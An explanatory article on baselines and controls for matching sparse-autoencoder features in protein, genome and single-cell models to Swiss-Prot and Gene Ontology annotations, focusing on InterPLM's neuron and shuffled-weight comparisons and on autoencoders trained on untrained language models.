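# Baselines and controls for matching model features to biological annotations

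## Annotation agreement and the comparisons that test it

Biological foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of protein sequences, genomes or gene-expression measurements. The training data have no labels for function; a protein model typically learns by predicting masked amino acids. To find out whether such a model has still learned biology, researchers look for single units inside it whose activity matches the entries in a curated database. Annotation agreement is how closely the two match. For example, a unit may respond at the positions where a database records a disulfide bond (a chemical link between two cysteine amino acids) and almost nowhere else.

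A model feature can match a biological annotation even if the model has learned no biology. Amino acid identity alone predicts some annotations, and a search through thousands of units turns up a few good matches by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement with one component removed or scrambled, such as the model's training or the true labels, to see how much of the agreement remains without it.

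### From tokens to features

A model reads its input as a series of tokens, the smallest pieces it handles separately. In protein language models such as Meta's ESM-2, a token is one amino acid, called a residue when it is part of a protein chain. Genome models can use single nucleotides, the letters of DNA, as tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) studies one such model, HyenaDNA, which reads stretches of 32,000 nucleotides. In single-cell models, which read one cell's gene activity at a time, a token is a gene. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers two of these models: Geneformer, which receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, and scGPT, which receives each gene's identity and expression value. In that paper, a Geneformer input averages about 2,000 genes, so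 2,000 cells yield about four million tokens.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation vector, which every layer updates. The list has 320 entries in the smallest ESM-2 model, 1,280 in the version with 650 million parameters, 1,152 in Geneformer and 512 in scGPT. After a few layers, the vector for a cysteine also reflects the residues around it.

A neuron is one coordinate of a model's own activations, but papers apply the word to different coordinates. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) uses it for the 320 numbers that pass from one layer of ESM-2 to the next, which other papers call embedding or residual-stream dimensions. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) tests those dimensions and, separately, the neurons of ESM-2's feedforward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each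 token independently.

Researchers doubt that neurons are the right units to compare with database annotations, because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives this hypothesis as the main motivation for the method described next. A space of 320 dimensions has room for only 320 mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Single neurons become ambiguous, however, because one neuron can respond to several concepts. Suppose a vector of two numbers represents "helix" as (1, 0), "zinc finger" as (0, 1) and "signal peptide" as (0.7, 0.7). The first number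 is then high for both helices and signal peptides.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing, leaving the original model untouched. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into $m$ feature activations, with $m$ much larger than $n$:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

The function $f$ sets most of the results to zero; a common choice, ReLU, zeroes every negative value. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

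$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

A feature is one of the $m$ hidden units, with its activation $z_j$ and its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ (some papers say "latent"), and the dictionary is the whole set. The encoder settles when a feature fires, the decoder what it contributes when it does. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

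where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once; $\lambda$ sets the balance. Some variants drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest activations. In Simon and Zou's case 320 numbers become 10,240 features.

This loss uses no biological information, so the autoencoder is not trained to match its features to database entries. A low loss also does not guarantee meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions they chose, a few common and most rare, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. The true directions in a real model are unknown, which makes biological databases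 attractive as an outside check.

### The databases

Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of UniProt, a public database of proteins. An expert curator evaluates the information in each Swiss-Prot record (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*), while automated systems annotate the unreviewed part, TrEMBL. The release of 4 November 2026 holds 576,073 entries, with 222,451 domains, 142,656 disulfide bonds and more than 1.3 million binding-site annotations (UniProt, 2026). For 66.9% of the entries, the evidence that the protein exists is its similarity to a known relative.

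The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for what genes do, with 39,906 terms for molecular functions, cellular locations and biological processes. An annotation links a gene product to a term, based on evidence ranging from direct experiments to computational inference. In *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) call the ontology the standard tool for enrichment analysis and warn that revisions to it can change the results. Curators retired 4,173 terms in three years.

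A concept here is one such category treated as a yes/no label on residues, nucleotides or genes. The "no" labels are less reliable, because an annotation may simply be missing. Simon and Zou describe a feature that fires on a short motif called the Nudix box. It also fires on the motif in one protein where Swiss-Prot has no such label but InterPro, another database, does record it. Such gaps cause a unit's correct activations to be counted as errors. They should lower the scores of features and baselines alike, so they distort absolute scores more than comparisons.

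### Scoring agreement

Take 10,000 residues, of which 200 carry a disulfide-bond label, and a feature that fires on 150. The counts are invented.

| | Annotated | Not annotated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Feature silent | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that land on annotated residues, here 120/150 = 0.80. Recall is the share of annotated residues on which the feature fires, here 120/200 = 0.60. Some studies instead use a domain-adjusted recall, which counts an annotated region as found if the feature fires anywhere in it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, and is low whenever either is low. F1 also depends on how common the concept is. For a concept that covers 40% of all residues, a unit that always fires has precision 0.40 and recall 1, so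 its F1 is 0.57 even though it detects nothing.

F1 requires a threshold above which a feature counts as firing, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a random annotated residue has a higher activation than a random unannotated one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the feature in the table is simply on or off, its AUROC is 0.80. If it fired on 980 unannotated residues instead of 30, its AUROC would fall only to 0.75, but its F1 would fall from 0.69 to 0.18 because false positives would outnumber true positives eight to one. A feature can therefore have a fairly high AUROC for a rare concept even when most of the residues it fires on are unannotated.

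Single-cell studies mostly score enrichment. In this setting, the 10,000 items are genes, the 200 are members of a Gene Ontology term, and the 150 are the genes on which a feature is most active. The overlap expected by chance is 150 × 200 / 10,000 = 3 genes, so an overlap of 120 is a 40-fold enrichment. An overlap of 12 would still be a fourfold enrichment, and random draws reach 12 less than once in ten thousand times, but the F1 would be only 0.07. Enrichment can therefore be statistically significant for a feature that misses nearly the whole term. The calculation also assumes that every gene is equally likely to reach the top of the list. Where some genes turn up in almost every cell, researchers need a matched null, which is a chance comparison that holds gene frequency or another known confounder fixed.

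### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or embedding dimensions | Raw coordinates replace the features | Trained model, data, labels | What does the autoencoder add? |
| Untrained or weight-shuffled model | The model's weights; a new autoencoder trains on the result | Architecture, data, labels | What does training the model add? |
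| Random dictionary | Some or all of the dictionary is random | Trained model, data, labels | What does learning the directions add? |
| Shuffled sequences | The order of residues | Model, features, amino acid composition | What does residue order add? |
| Permuted labels | Which items carry which annotation | Model, features, activations | How much agreement do chance and the search for the best match produce? |

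The controls named in the first column can be built in different ways. An untrained model may have the weights it had before its first training step, or new weights drawn at random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, use both, and give the new weights the mean and variance of the trained ones, since the size of the weights alone affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Simon and Zou shuffle the trained values within each weight matrix and bias, which preserves the values but not their arrangement. Random dictionaries also vary, and Korznikov and colleagues use versions that are only partly random. In one, they freeze the decoder at random directions and train the encoder. In another, they freeze the encoder's random weights, so that chance largely determines when each feature fires, and train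 the decoder.

A good result on one of these comparisons is no evidence about the others. For example, a feature that fires on every cysteine, scored against disulfide bonds, may beat all the neurons if none of them isolates cysteine. It will easily beat permuted labels, because disulfide bonds form between cysteines. But an autoencoder on an untrained model can supply the same feature, since the identity of each residue is part of the input, and the feature can still detect cysteines after the sequence is shuffled. Studies of randomised models have found similar features. Simon and Zou found features for individual amino acids in their weight-shuffled ESM-2, and Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised language models tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens.

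The opposite is just as possible. A single neuron in the trained model might match protein kinase domains as closely as the best autoencoder feature does, while nothing in an untrained model comes close. In that case, the model learned something about kinases in training, but the autoencoder didn't help find it.

### Searching for the best match

Studies rarely fix in advance which unit should match which concept. They score every unit against every concept and report the best matches. In a large enough search, some pairs score well by chance even if no unit represents any of the concepts. For example, 10,000 features and 400 concepts make four million pairs. If one pair in ten thousand gets a high score by chance, the search returns 400 high-scoring pairs. These figures are realistic. Simon and Zou compare 10,240 features with 433 concepts at five activation thresholds, which gives about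 22 million scores per layer.

High scores arise by chance most easily for rare concepts. Suppose 10,000 units output pure noise, and each is scored by AUROC on a concept with ten annotated residues and a very large number of unannotated ones. A typical unit will score near 0.5, but the best will reach about 0.83. With 1,000 annotated residues, the best would stay below 0.54. Even that figure is optimistic if the 1,000 residues come from a handful of proteins, because residues of the same protein are not independent observations.

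In a famous neuroscience example of the same error, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotion, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Among the many combinations of layer and principal component, some correlate with the sentiment of 300 film reviews at the usual 5% level. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes this artefact, but not what the paper treats as the harder cases, where an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Identifying those cases requires a comparison with an untrained model.

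The usual safeguard in protein work is to choose feature-concept pairs on one part of the data and score them on another. Simon and Zou draw 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins at random and split them into halves. For each concept, they pick the feature with the highest F1 on the first half and report its F1 on the second. The noise unit that reached 0.83 by luck would fall to about 0.5 on new data. When they count matching pairs, they require an F1 above 0.5 in both halves. If each of the four million pairs had a one in ten thousand chance of passing by luck in each half, independently, the expected number passing in both would be 0.04.

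The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the two halves are independent. Swiss-Prot contains many closely related proteins, including proteins from more than a dozen strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and a random split puts relatives in both halves. A unit that happens to respond to one protein family in the first half will respond to it again in the second. Hinjos and Urcelay guard against part of this by taking their unannotated residues from the same proteins as the annotated ones, so recognising the protein is not enough to tell them apart. They shortlist units on training data, choose one by its validation score, and report its AUROC on proteins they did not use to choose it.

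Held-out scoring also doesn't correct for the number of candidates searched. A dictionary of 10,240 features gives each concept 32 times as many candidates as 320 neurons do. Even without luck, a larger pool can contain a better match because more directions, even arbitrary ones, cover more of the space. Comparing against a random dictionary with the same number of features removes that advantage, which neither the neuron comparison nor held-out data can do.

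## InterPLM: protein features against neurons and shuffled weights

In InterPLM, Simon and Zou compare features from autoencoders trained on ESM-2 with the model's neurons, which are far fewer, and with features from autoencoders of the same size trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. They report that up to 2,548 features in one layer match a Swiss-Prot concept, against at most 46 neurons. No feature from the shuffled model matched any biological concept. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, which preceded publication in *Nature Methods* in October 2025, and cover only the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers.

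### From activations to a count of matches

Simon and Zou ran five million protein sequences through ESM-2 and recorded the 320 activations for each residue after every layer. The sequences came from UniRef50, the database Meta used to train ESM-2. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with 10,240 features each, varying the learning rate and the sparsity penalty. They kept the one whose best features had the highest average F1 on Swiss-Prot concepts, measured on a fifth of the validation proteins. The training loss contains no biological labels, but they used labels to choose which autoencoder to report for each layer.

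InterPLM divided each feature's activations by their maximum over 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, scaling them to between 0 and 1. For each concept, it tried five thresholds for counting a feature as firing (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the one with the best F1. The 433 concepts each have more than 10 annotated domains or more than 1,500 annotated residues in the 25,000 validation proteins. A feature counts as matching a concept if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on both the validation proteins and the 25,000 test proteins.

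### Domain-adjusted recall

InterPLM calculates F1 from per-residue precision and domain-adjusted recall, which counts an annotated region as found if the feature fires on at least one residue in it. Simon and Zou introduced this rule because many features respond to only a small part of a long region.

InterPLM gives the example of a feature that fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set has 45 of these domains, each hundreds of residues long. The feature fires in all of them and nowhere else, so its precision is 1.0. Its residue-level recall is only 0.011, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1.0 × 0.011 / 1.011, or about 0.02. Its domain-adjusted recall is 1.0 because it fires in every domain, and this raises the F1 to 1.0.

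The adjustment also makes the cutoff of 0.5 easier to reach. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R} > \frac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad R\,(4P-1) > P$$

If a unit fires at least once in every annotated domain, $R = 1$ and the condition becomes $P > 1/3$, so almost two thirds of its firings can fall outside the annotation. Simon and Zou describe three features that pass the cutoff and carry the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped domain in the outer membrane of bacteria. One is specific to this domain and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels in general and score 0.793 and 0.611. If their recall is close to 1, their precision is about 0.66 and 0.44, so more than half of the lowest-scoring feature's firings fall outside the labelled domain.

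A unit that fires on a random 1% of residues will hit about 95% of domains that are 300 residues long. But its precision will only equal the concept's share of all residues, so it can't pass unless the concept covers more than a third of the data. For a domain that covers one residue in a thousand, a precision above one third means that the unit's firings land on the domain over 300 times as often as expected by chance. A match on a rare domain is therefore good evidence that the unit responds to a type of protein, but much weaker evidence that it locates the domain within the protein.

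Swiss-Prot divides one bacterial enzyme into a region called "Uridylyltransferase" and another called "Uridylyl-removing", and both appear in Simon and Zou's list of matched concepts. Suppose each region covers 40% of the enzyme, and a feature fires at positions scattered all along the enzyme and in no other protein. Its precision is 0.4 for each region and its domain-adjusted recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.57 for both, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. We can't tell from the published counts how many matches are of this kind.

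The adjustment doesn't help annotations of a single residue, such as an active site, because the domain is just that residue. This may partly explain a result in a later study that used the same score, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025). Its autoencoders, trained on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, had a matching feature for about 76% of domain concepts but only 14 to 16% of short motifs. Motifs may also be harder for the model to represent, or have more missing labels, and the score alone isn't enough to separate these explanations.

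### The neuron baseline and the size of the dictionary

Simon and Zou scored neurons with the same code. They rescaled each of the 320 coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and passed them through a dummy autoencoder that returns its input unchanged.

| | Features, trained model | Neurons, trained model | Features, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Autoencoders trained per layer | 20 | none | 6 |
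| Most matches in any layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Matches as a share of units | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The 55-fold gap between 2,548 and 46 comes mostly from dictionary size. Dividing each count by the number of units reduces the ratio to about 1.7, and even this may slightly overstate the features' advantage. The preprint's methods describe counting feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts counts twice, but the legend to the results figure describes counting features. If 2,548 is the number of pairs, the share of matching features is below 25%. Simon and Zou also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers.

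Another weakness of the raw count is that it rises whenever an autoencoder spreads one concept over more features. The best layer has at least 18 matches for every concept it covers. Features that match the same concept can differ. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, trained similar autoencoders on the same ESM-2 model and describe four features that share one label for an ATP-binding domain but fire on different parts of it. Still, a count of 2,548 does not show how much biology the features cover. The count can also vary much more than the number of concepts covered. Parsan and colleagues trained two kinds of autoencoder, both with 20,480 features, on the 8-million-parameter model. One produced 844 matching pairs covering 95 concepts, and the other produced 287 covering 72.

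The number of concepts matched is a better basis for comparison, and the features still lead clearly, with 143 concepts to the neurons' 15. It makes no sense to divide this number by dictionary size, since a concept counts once however many units match it. The neurons match only large domains, such as protein kinases and ABC transporters, and disordered regions. The features match most of the same domains and many more, along with disulfide bonds, signal peptides, zinc fingers and short motifs.

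Part of this lead could come from how Simon and Zou rescaled the neurons. A feature is zero on most residues and its scale starts at zero, so even a threshold of 0.15 picks out a meaningful set of residues. A neuron takes positive and negative values, and rescaling sets its lowest value to 0. Suppose a neuron's values follow a normal distribution and run from five standard deviations below the mean to five above. It would then exceed thresholds of 0 and 0.15 on practically every residue, and 0.5 on half of them. It would exceed 0.6, which is one standard deviation above the mean, on 16% of residues, and 0.8, which is three above, on 0.135%. Simon and Zou used no threshold between 0.6 and 0.8.

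That gap lowers scores for some concepts more than others. If this neuron ranked residues perfectly for a concept that covers 1% of them, its precision at 0.6 would be only 0.06. At 0.8, all of its firings would be correct. If the concept were a long domain, those firings would touch nearly every copy, so F1 would be close to 1. But for a single-residue site, recall would be 0.135 and F1 would be 0.24, too low for the neuron to count as a match. The neurons' actual matches are almost all domains, which fits this account but fits equally well with neurons that detect only large protein families. Setting thresholds at percentiles of each neuron's values would settle the question with little extra computation. Hinjos and Urcelay use a score that needs no threshold and find that single dimensions of the same model outperform features on some concepts, including active sites.

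The sign of a neuron's activation is a smaller issue. This procedure counts a neuron as firing only when it exceeds a threshold, so a neuron that drops to very low values on a concept can never match it. Scoring each neuron a second time with its sign reversed would give 640 candidates. If the reversed neurons matched as many concepts as the originals, with no overlap, the total would be 30 concepts, still far short of 143.

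Neither correction accounts for the size of the pool. Doing so would require a random dictionary of 10,240 directions, which Simon and Zou did not test. If random directions match concepts as often as neurons do, about 1,470 of them (14%) would match, which is more than half of the features' total.

Concept coverage would probably rise much less. If each concept has one best direction and activations vary equally in all directions, the neuron closest to that direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with it, where 1 is perfect alignment. The closest of 10,240 random directions would reach about 0.21. Both are far from 1, so a random expansion would add few concepts under these assumptions. But real activations do not vary equally in all directions, and many directions may pick up the same concept, so it would take an experiment to find out how many of the 143 concepts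 would remain unique to trained features.

Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, accepted both of InterPLM's baselines as validation without raising this issue. They asked why the study stopped at the smallest ESM-2, and whether BLAST, the standard search for similar sequences, would already supply the missing annotations that Simon and Zou found with their features. BLAST would also be a good additional baseline for the main result, because the score strongly rewards recognising a protein family.

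### The weight-shuffled model

For the other baseline, Simon and Zou ran the same proteins through the weight-shuffled ESM-2, trained new autoencoders on its activations, and selected and scored them as before. No feature in any layer matched a biological concept, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid.

The model with shuffled weights still gives each of the 20 amino acids its own input vector, and its attention layers still mix information between positions. But amino acids with similar chemistry no longer have similar vectors, and no layer is adapted to the output of the one before it. An autoencoder can still identify leucine residues from the activations, since each layer adds to the input without erasing it. Identifying residues that belong to a kinase is apparently no longer possible, because it requires the model to combine many residues in a particular way.

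The result also shows that a lenient score and a search through 22 million combinations are not enough to produce matches. The shuffled model's dictionary has 10,240 features, as the trained one does, and was scored with the same domain-adjusted recall. Any cysteine detectors among its amino acid features must have scored below 0.5 on disulfide bonds, so amino acid identity alone does not reach the cutoff for that concept.

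The shuffled model got less tuning, with 6 autoencoders per layer to choose from instead of 20. This matters little, because the best of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average only 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of 6, which is too small a difference to explain a drop from thousands of matches to none. The range of settings may also have suited the shuffled model poorly. If its activation vectors are, say, ten times smaller, the squared reconstruction error shrinks a hundredfold but the sparsity penalty only tenfold, so the same penalty setting is effectively ten times as strict. The preprint reports reconstruction quality only for the trained model's six autoencoders. But an autoencoder that had failed outright would not have learned hundreds of clean amino acid features, so bad settings are unlikely to be the main explanation.

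The zero also doesn't mean that the shuffled model lacks biological information. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) uses a larger ESM-2 with randomised weights as a control, on the grounds that such a network still places similar sequences close together. Related proteins tend to have related functions, so a classifier that reads the whole vector, averaged over a protein, can use this similarity even if the network is untrained. InterPLM has a narrower test, which is whether a single feature picks out the annotated residues with an F1 above 0.5. A count at a fixed cutoff also can't distinguish best scores of 0.4 from best scores of 0.04.

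Within those limits, this comparison is the strongest evidence in the study. It shows that features aligned with Swiss-Prot domains depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. It does not show that the autoencoder was needed to find them, because both sides of the comparison use one. Heap and colleagues found much less separation between trained and randomised networks in text models, but they used a different score.

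The amino acid features also matter for InterPLM's test of automatically written feature descriptions. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe 1,200 features and then to predict from each description how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. They report no such figure for neurons or for the shuffled model, whose amino acid features should be easy to describe.

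Evidence from another protein model suggests that tests based on language models can give high scores to such features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They showed a language model five stretches of sequence, four where a feature fires and one where it does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that used only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time, and 16 of the 17 features that passed the language model's test also passed the rule's test. The prompt told the language model to start from amino acid identity, which probably strengthened the effect.

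### How later studies use the score

Parsan and colleagues follow InterPLM's scoring closely and use it to compare models of different sizes. Features from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 match 233 of 476 concepts, while those from the 8-million-parameter model match at most 95. Each dictionary has 20,480 features, so dictionary size can't explain the difference. But they don't score neurons or a model with shuffled weights. The larger model has 2,560 dimensions per layer instead of 320, and its neurons may well match more concepts too.

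*ProtSAE* (2025) cites Simon and Zou for its F1 score but uses ordinary recall and eight thresholds, so its values are not comparable with theirs. It compares its method with other autoencoders, another dictionary method and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels. These comparisons show whether *ProtSAE* is better than the alternatives, but not how high a random or untrained baseline would score.

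Setlur and colleagues keep the InterPLM training recipe but replace the score and the baselines. They test whether database labels, sequence motifs, position in the chain or local backbone shape can predict where a feature fires. As a chance baseline, they shuffle the firing positions within each protein 100 times. They also group similar sequences and draw at most one protein from each group, which handles close relatives better than InterPLM's random split.

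By this test, 87 to 95% of features have a significant annotation, depending on the layer. But most of the geometric matches are weak. Setlur and colleagues grade them by the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision across thresholds). Chance gives about 0.01, and 82 to 95% of the geometrically annotated features score below 0.3. Because chance is so low, even a weak match can easily be significant. This kind of permutation test also can't identify the amino acid features of a shuffled model as artefacts, because those features don't fire at random positions either.

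*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeats the neuron comparison, with very different results. It applies the domain-adjusted F1 to Boltz-1, the same structure predictor that Jedryszek and Crook used. Boltz-1 has a trunk, which processes the sequence, and a diffusion module, which generates the atomic coordinates. The best feature's F1 is only about 0.03 higher than the best neuron's in the trunk, and 0.01 lower in the diffusion module. However, features detect amino acid identity in the trunk much better than neurons do, with an F1 of about 0.86 against 0.36.

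Jedryszek and colleagues also built a chance baseline that accounts for the search for the best unit. They slid the labels along the sequence and repeated the whole search. Sliding preserves the length and spacing of the annotated regions but breaks their link to the activations. The resulting scores were close to zero for most concepts but higher for rare ones, where some of the apparently best features lost most of their lead over chance.

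The neuron gap may be so much smaller than in InterPLM for several reasons. The trunk autoencoder has 2,048 features for 384 dimensions, about five per dimension instead of 32, so its features outnumber the neurons by less. The comparison uses average scores, which do not jump when a unit crosses 0.5. Swiss-Prot labels were available for only 99 proteins, and Jedryszek and colleagues chose and scored the best units on the same data. Missing labels also lower the scores. A linear probe for helices reached an F1 of 0.85 against labels computed from protein structures but only 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, and 90% of its apparent false positives were helices. Boltz-1 is also a different kind of model from ESM-2, and its neurons may be easier to interpret. The result shows that a wide gap between features and neurons is not a general property of protein models, but it does not overturn InterPLM's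 143 concepts to 15.

The weight-shuffled model, InterPLM's more informative control, has had less influence. Parsan, Setlur, Jedryszek and their colleagues all draw their comparisons from trained weights.

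## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained language models

The weight-shuffled ESM-2 produced no feature that matched a biological concept, but a very similar control in text models gave almost the opposite result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, first released in January 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and had another language model describe the features in words. The descriptions fitted about as well as those of features from trained models. The revised version, a poster at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, is more cautious and reports similar scores "in many settings".

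### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with public weights from many points in training, including before the first step. They took models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five variants of each. A token's embedding is the vector with which it enters the model.

| Variant | Embeddings | All other weights | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
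|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random | Yes |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training | Yes |
| Control | Fresh noise for every token | Trained | No |

Unlike the others, this control keeps the trained network but replaces the input with random vectors, drawn anew for each token. Two occurrences of the word "circuit" in a passage get unrelated vectors, so the model's activations can't depend reliably on the text. A sensible score should therefore fall to chance.

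For each variant, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder keeps the 32 largest activations per token and has 64 features for every dimension of the model, so there are 32,768 features for the smallest Pythia (512 dimensions) and 262,144 for the largest (4,096 dimensions). The training data were 100 million tokens of web text and other documents. The overall results were the same when they repeated part of the work with a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active features on the 160-million-parameter model.

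### Testing a description

A dictionary this large has too many features to inspect one by one, so Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to describe them. They gave Llama passages in which a feature fires, and it wrote a sentence or two on what the passages have in common.

The main test of a description is called fuzzing. Llama receives the description and a set of passages in which certain tokens are enclosed in special characters, and has to pick out the passages where the feature fires on the marked tokens. The research group EleutherAI, whose members developed the test, also uses a version without marks called detection, in which the language model decides from the description alone whether the feature fires in a passage. The auto-interpretability score is the AUROC of these decisions, so a useless description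 scores about 0.5.

On both tests, the curves for trained and untrained models lie close together, and the control's curve is well below them. Heap and colleagues plot these results without tabulating averages, but for the largest model they list the fuzzing scores of 16 randomly sampled features per variant. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each of the two re-randomised versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. The samples are too small to distinguish the first four variants, but the control clearly scores lower.

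Scores rise with model size in every variant except the control, and the variants differ more in the small models than in the large ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that features become more specific as dictionaries grow. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest dictionary has fewer features than that, while the largest has enough for several per token, which is consistent with this explanation.

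Reconstruction error is hardly better at distinguishing the variants. The autoencoders reconstruct the activations of untrained models about as well as those of trained ones, and their errors tend to shrink in later layers. They often do far worse on the control's activations, where the errors tend to grow in later layers. The re-randomised models resemble the trained model more closely than the step 0 model does, probably because they keep the scale of the trained weights, as Heap and colleagues suggest. A biological study that uses freshly initialised weights as its only control therefore changes both the scale of the weights and what the model has learned.

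Another of their experiments shows that the auto-interpretability score depends little on the quality of the autoencoder. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained autoencoders with only two features per dimension and four active at a time. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but the scores stayed about the same. Scores did fall for autoencoders trained on only a million tokens, especially in the later layers.

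A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct description. In its five printed examples, one feature from a re-randomised model fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Parcourez". Its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude", and its fuzzing score is 0.946. The description may come from weaker activations that the examples don't show. But Llama's score could also reflect the same fragment being marked in passage after passage, which would make the description almost irrelevant to the score.

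In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarises a common reply to the study from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, which is that the results are valid but partly explained by the pipeline for writing and scoring descriptions. If repeated markings were the whole explanation, the similarity should vanish in the detection test, where no tokens are marked, but it doesn't. The more important weakness is that any description that predicts the firing passes both tests, however trivial it is.

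### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of model earn their scores with different kinds of features, and measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let $a_v$ be a feature's total activation on token $v$ over the passages that Llama used to describe it. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{a_v}{\sum_u a_u}$$

A feature that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero. Entropy rises as the activation spreads more evenly over more tokens. In the printed sample it never exceeds 0.74, and the control's features average only 0.54 even though they fire on many kinds of tokens.

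Splitting the 16 features per variant into earlier and later layers gives the following averages, each over eight features.

| | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
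| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, features from both trained and untrained models respond to one or a few tokens. In the later layers, the trained model's features respond to a wider range of tokens, while the untrained models' features still respond to only a few. The full sample of 100 features per autoencoder follows the same pattern. For example, a feature from layer 24 of a re-randomised model fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.960. A feature from layer 16 of the trained model, described as relating to death, mourning and memorials, has an entropy of 0.544 and scores 0.867.

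The trained model's description score falls with depth, probably because features that cover many tokens are harder to describe in a sentence. A comparison of average scores can therefore favour the untrained model. The difference between the models is clearer in individual features. In untrained models, description scores drop as entropy rises, but the trained model also has features with high entropy and high scores, which respond to many different tokens and still fit a single description.

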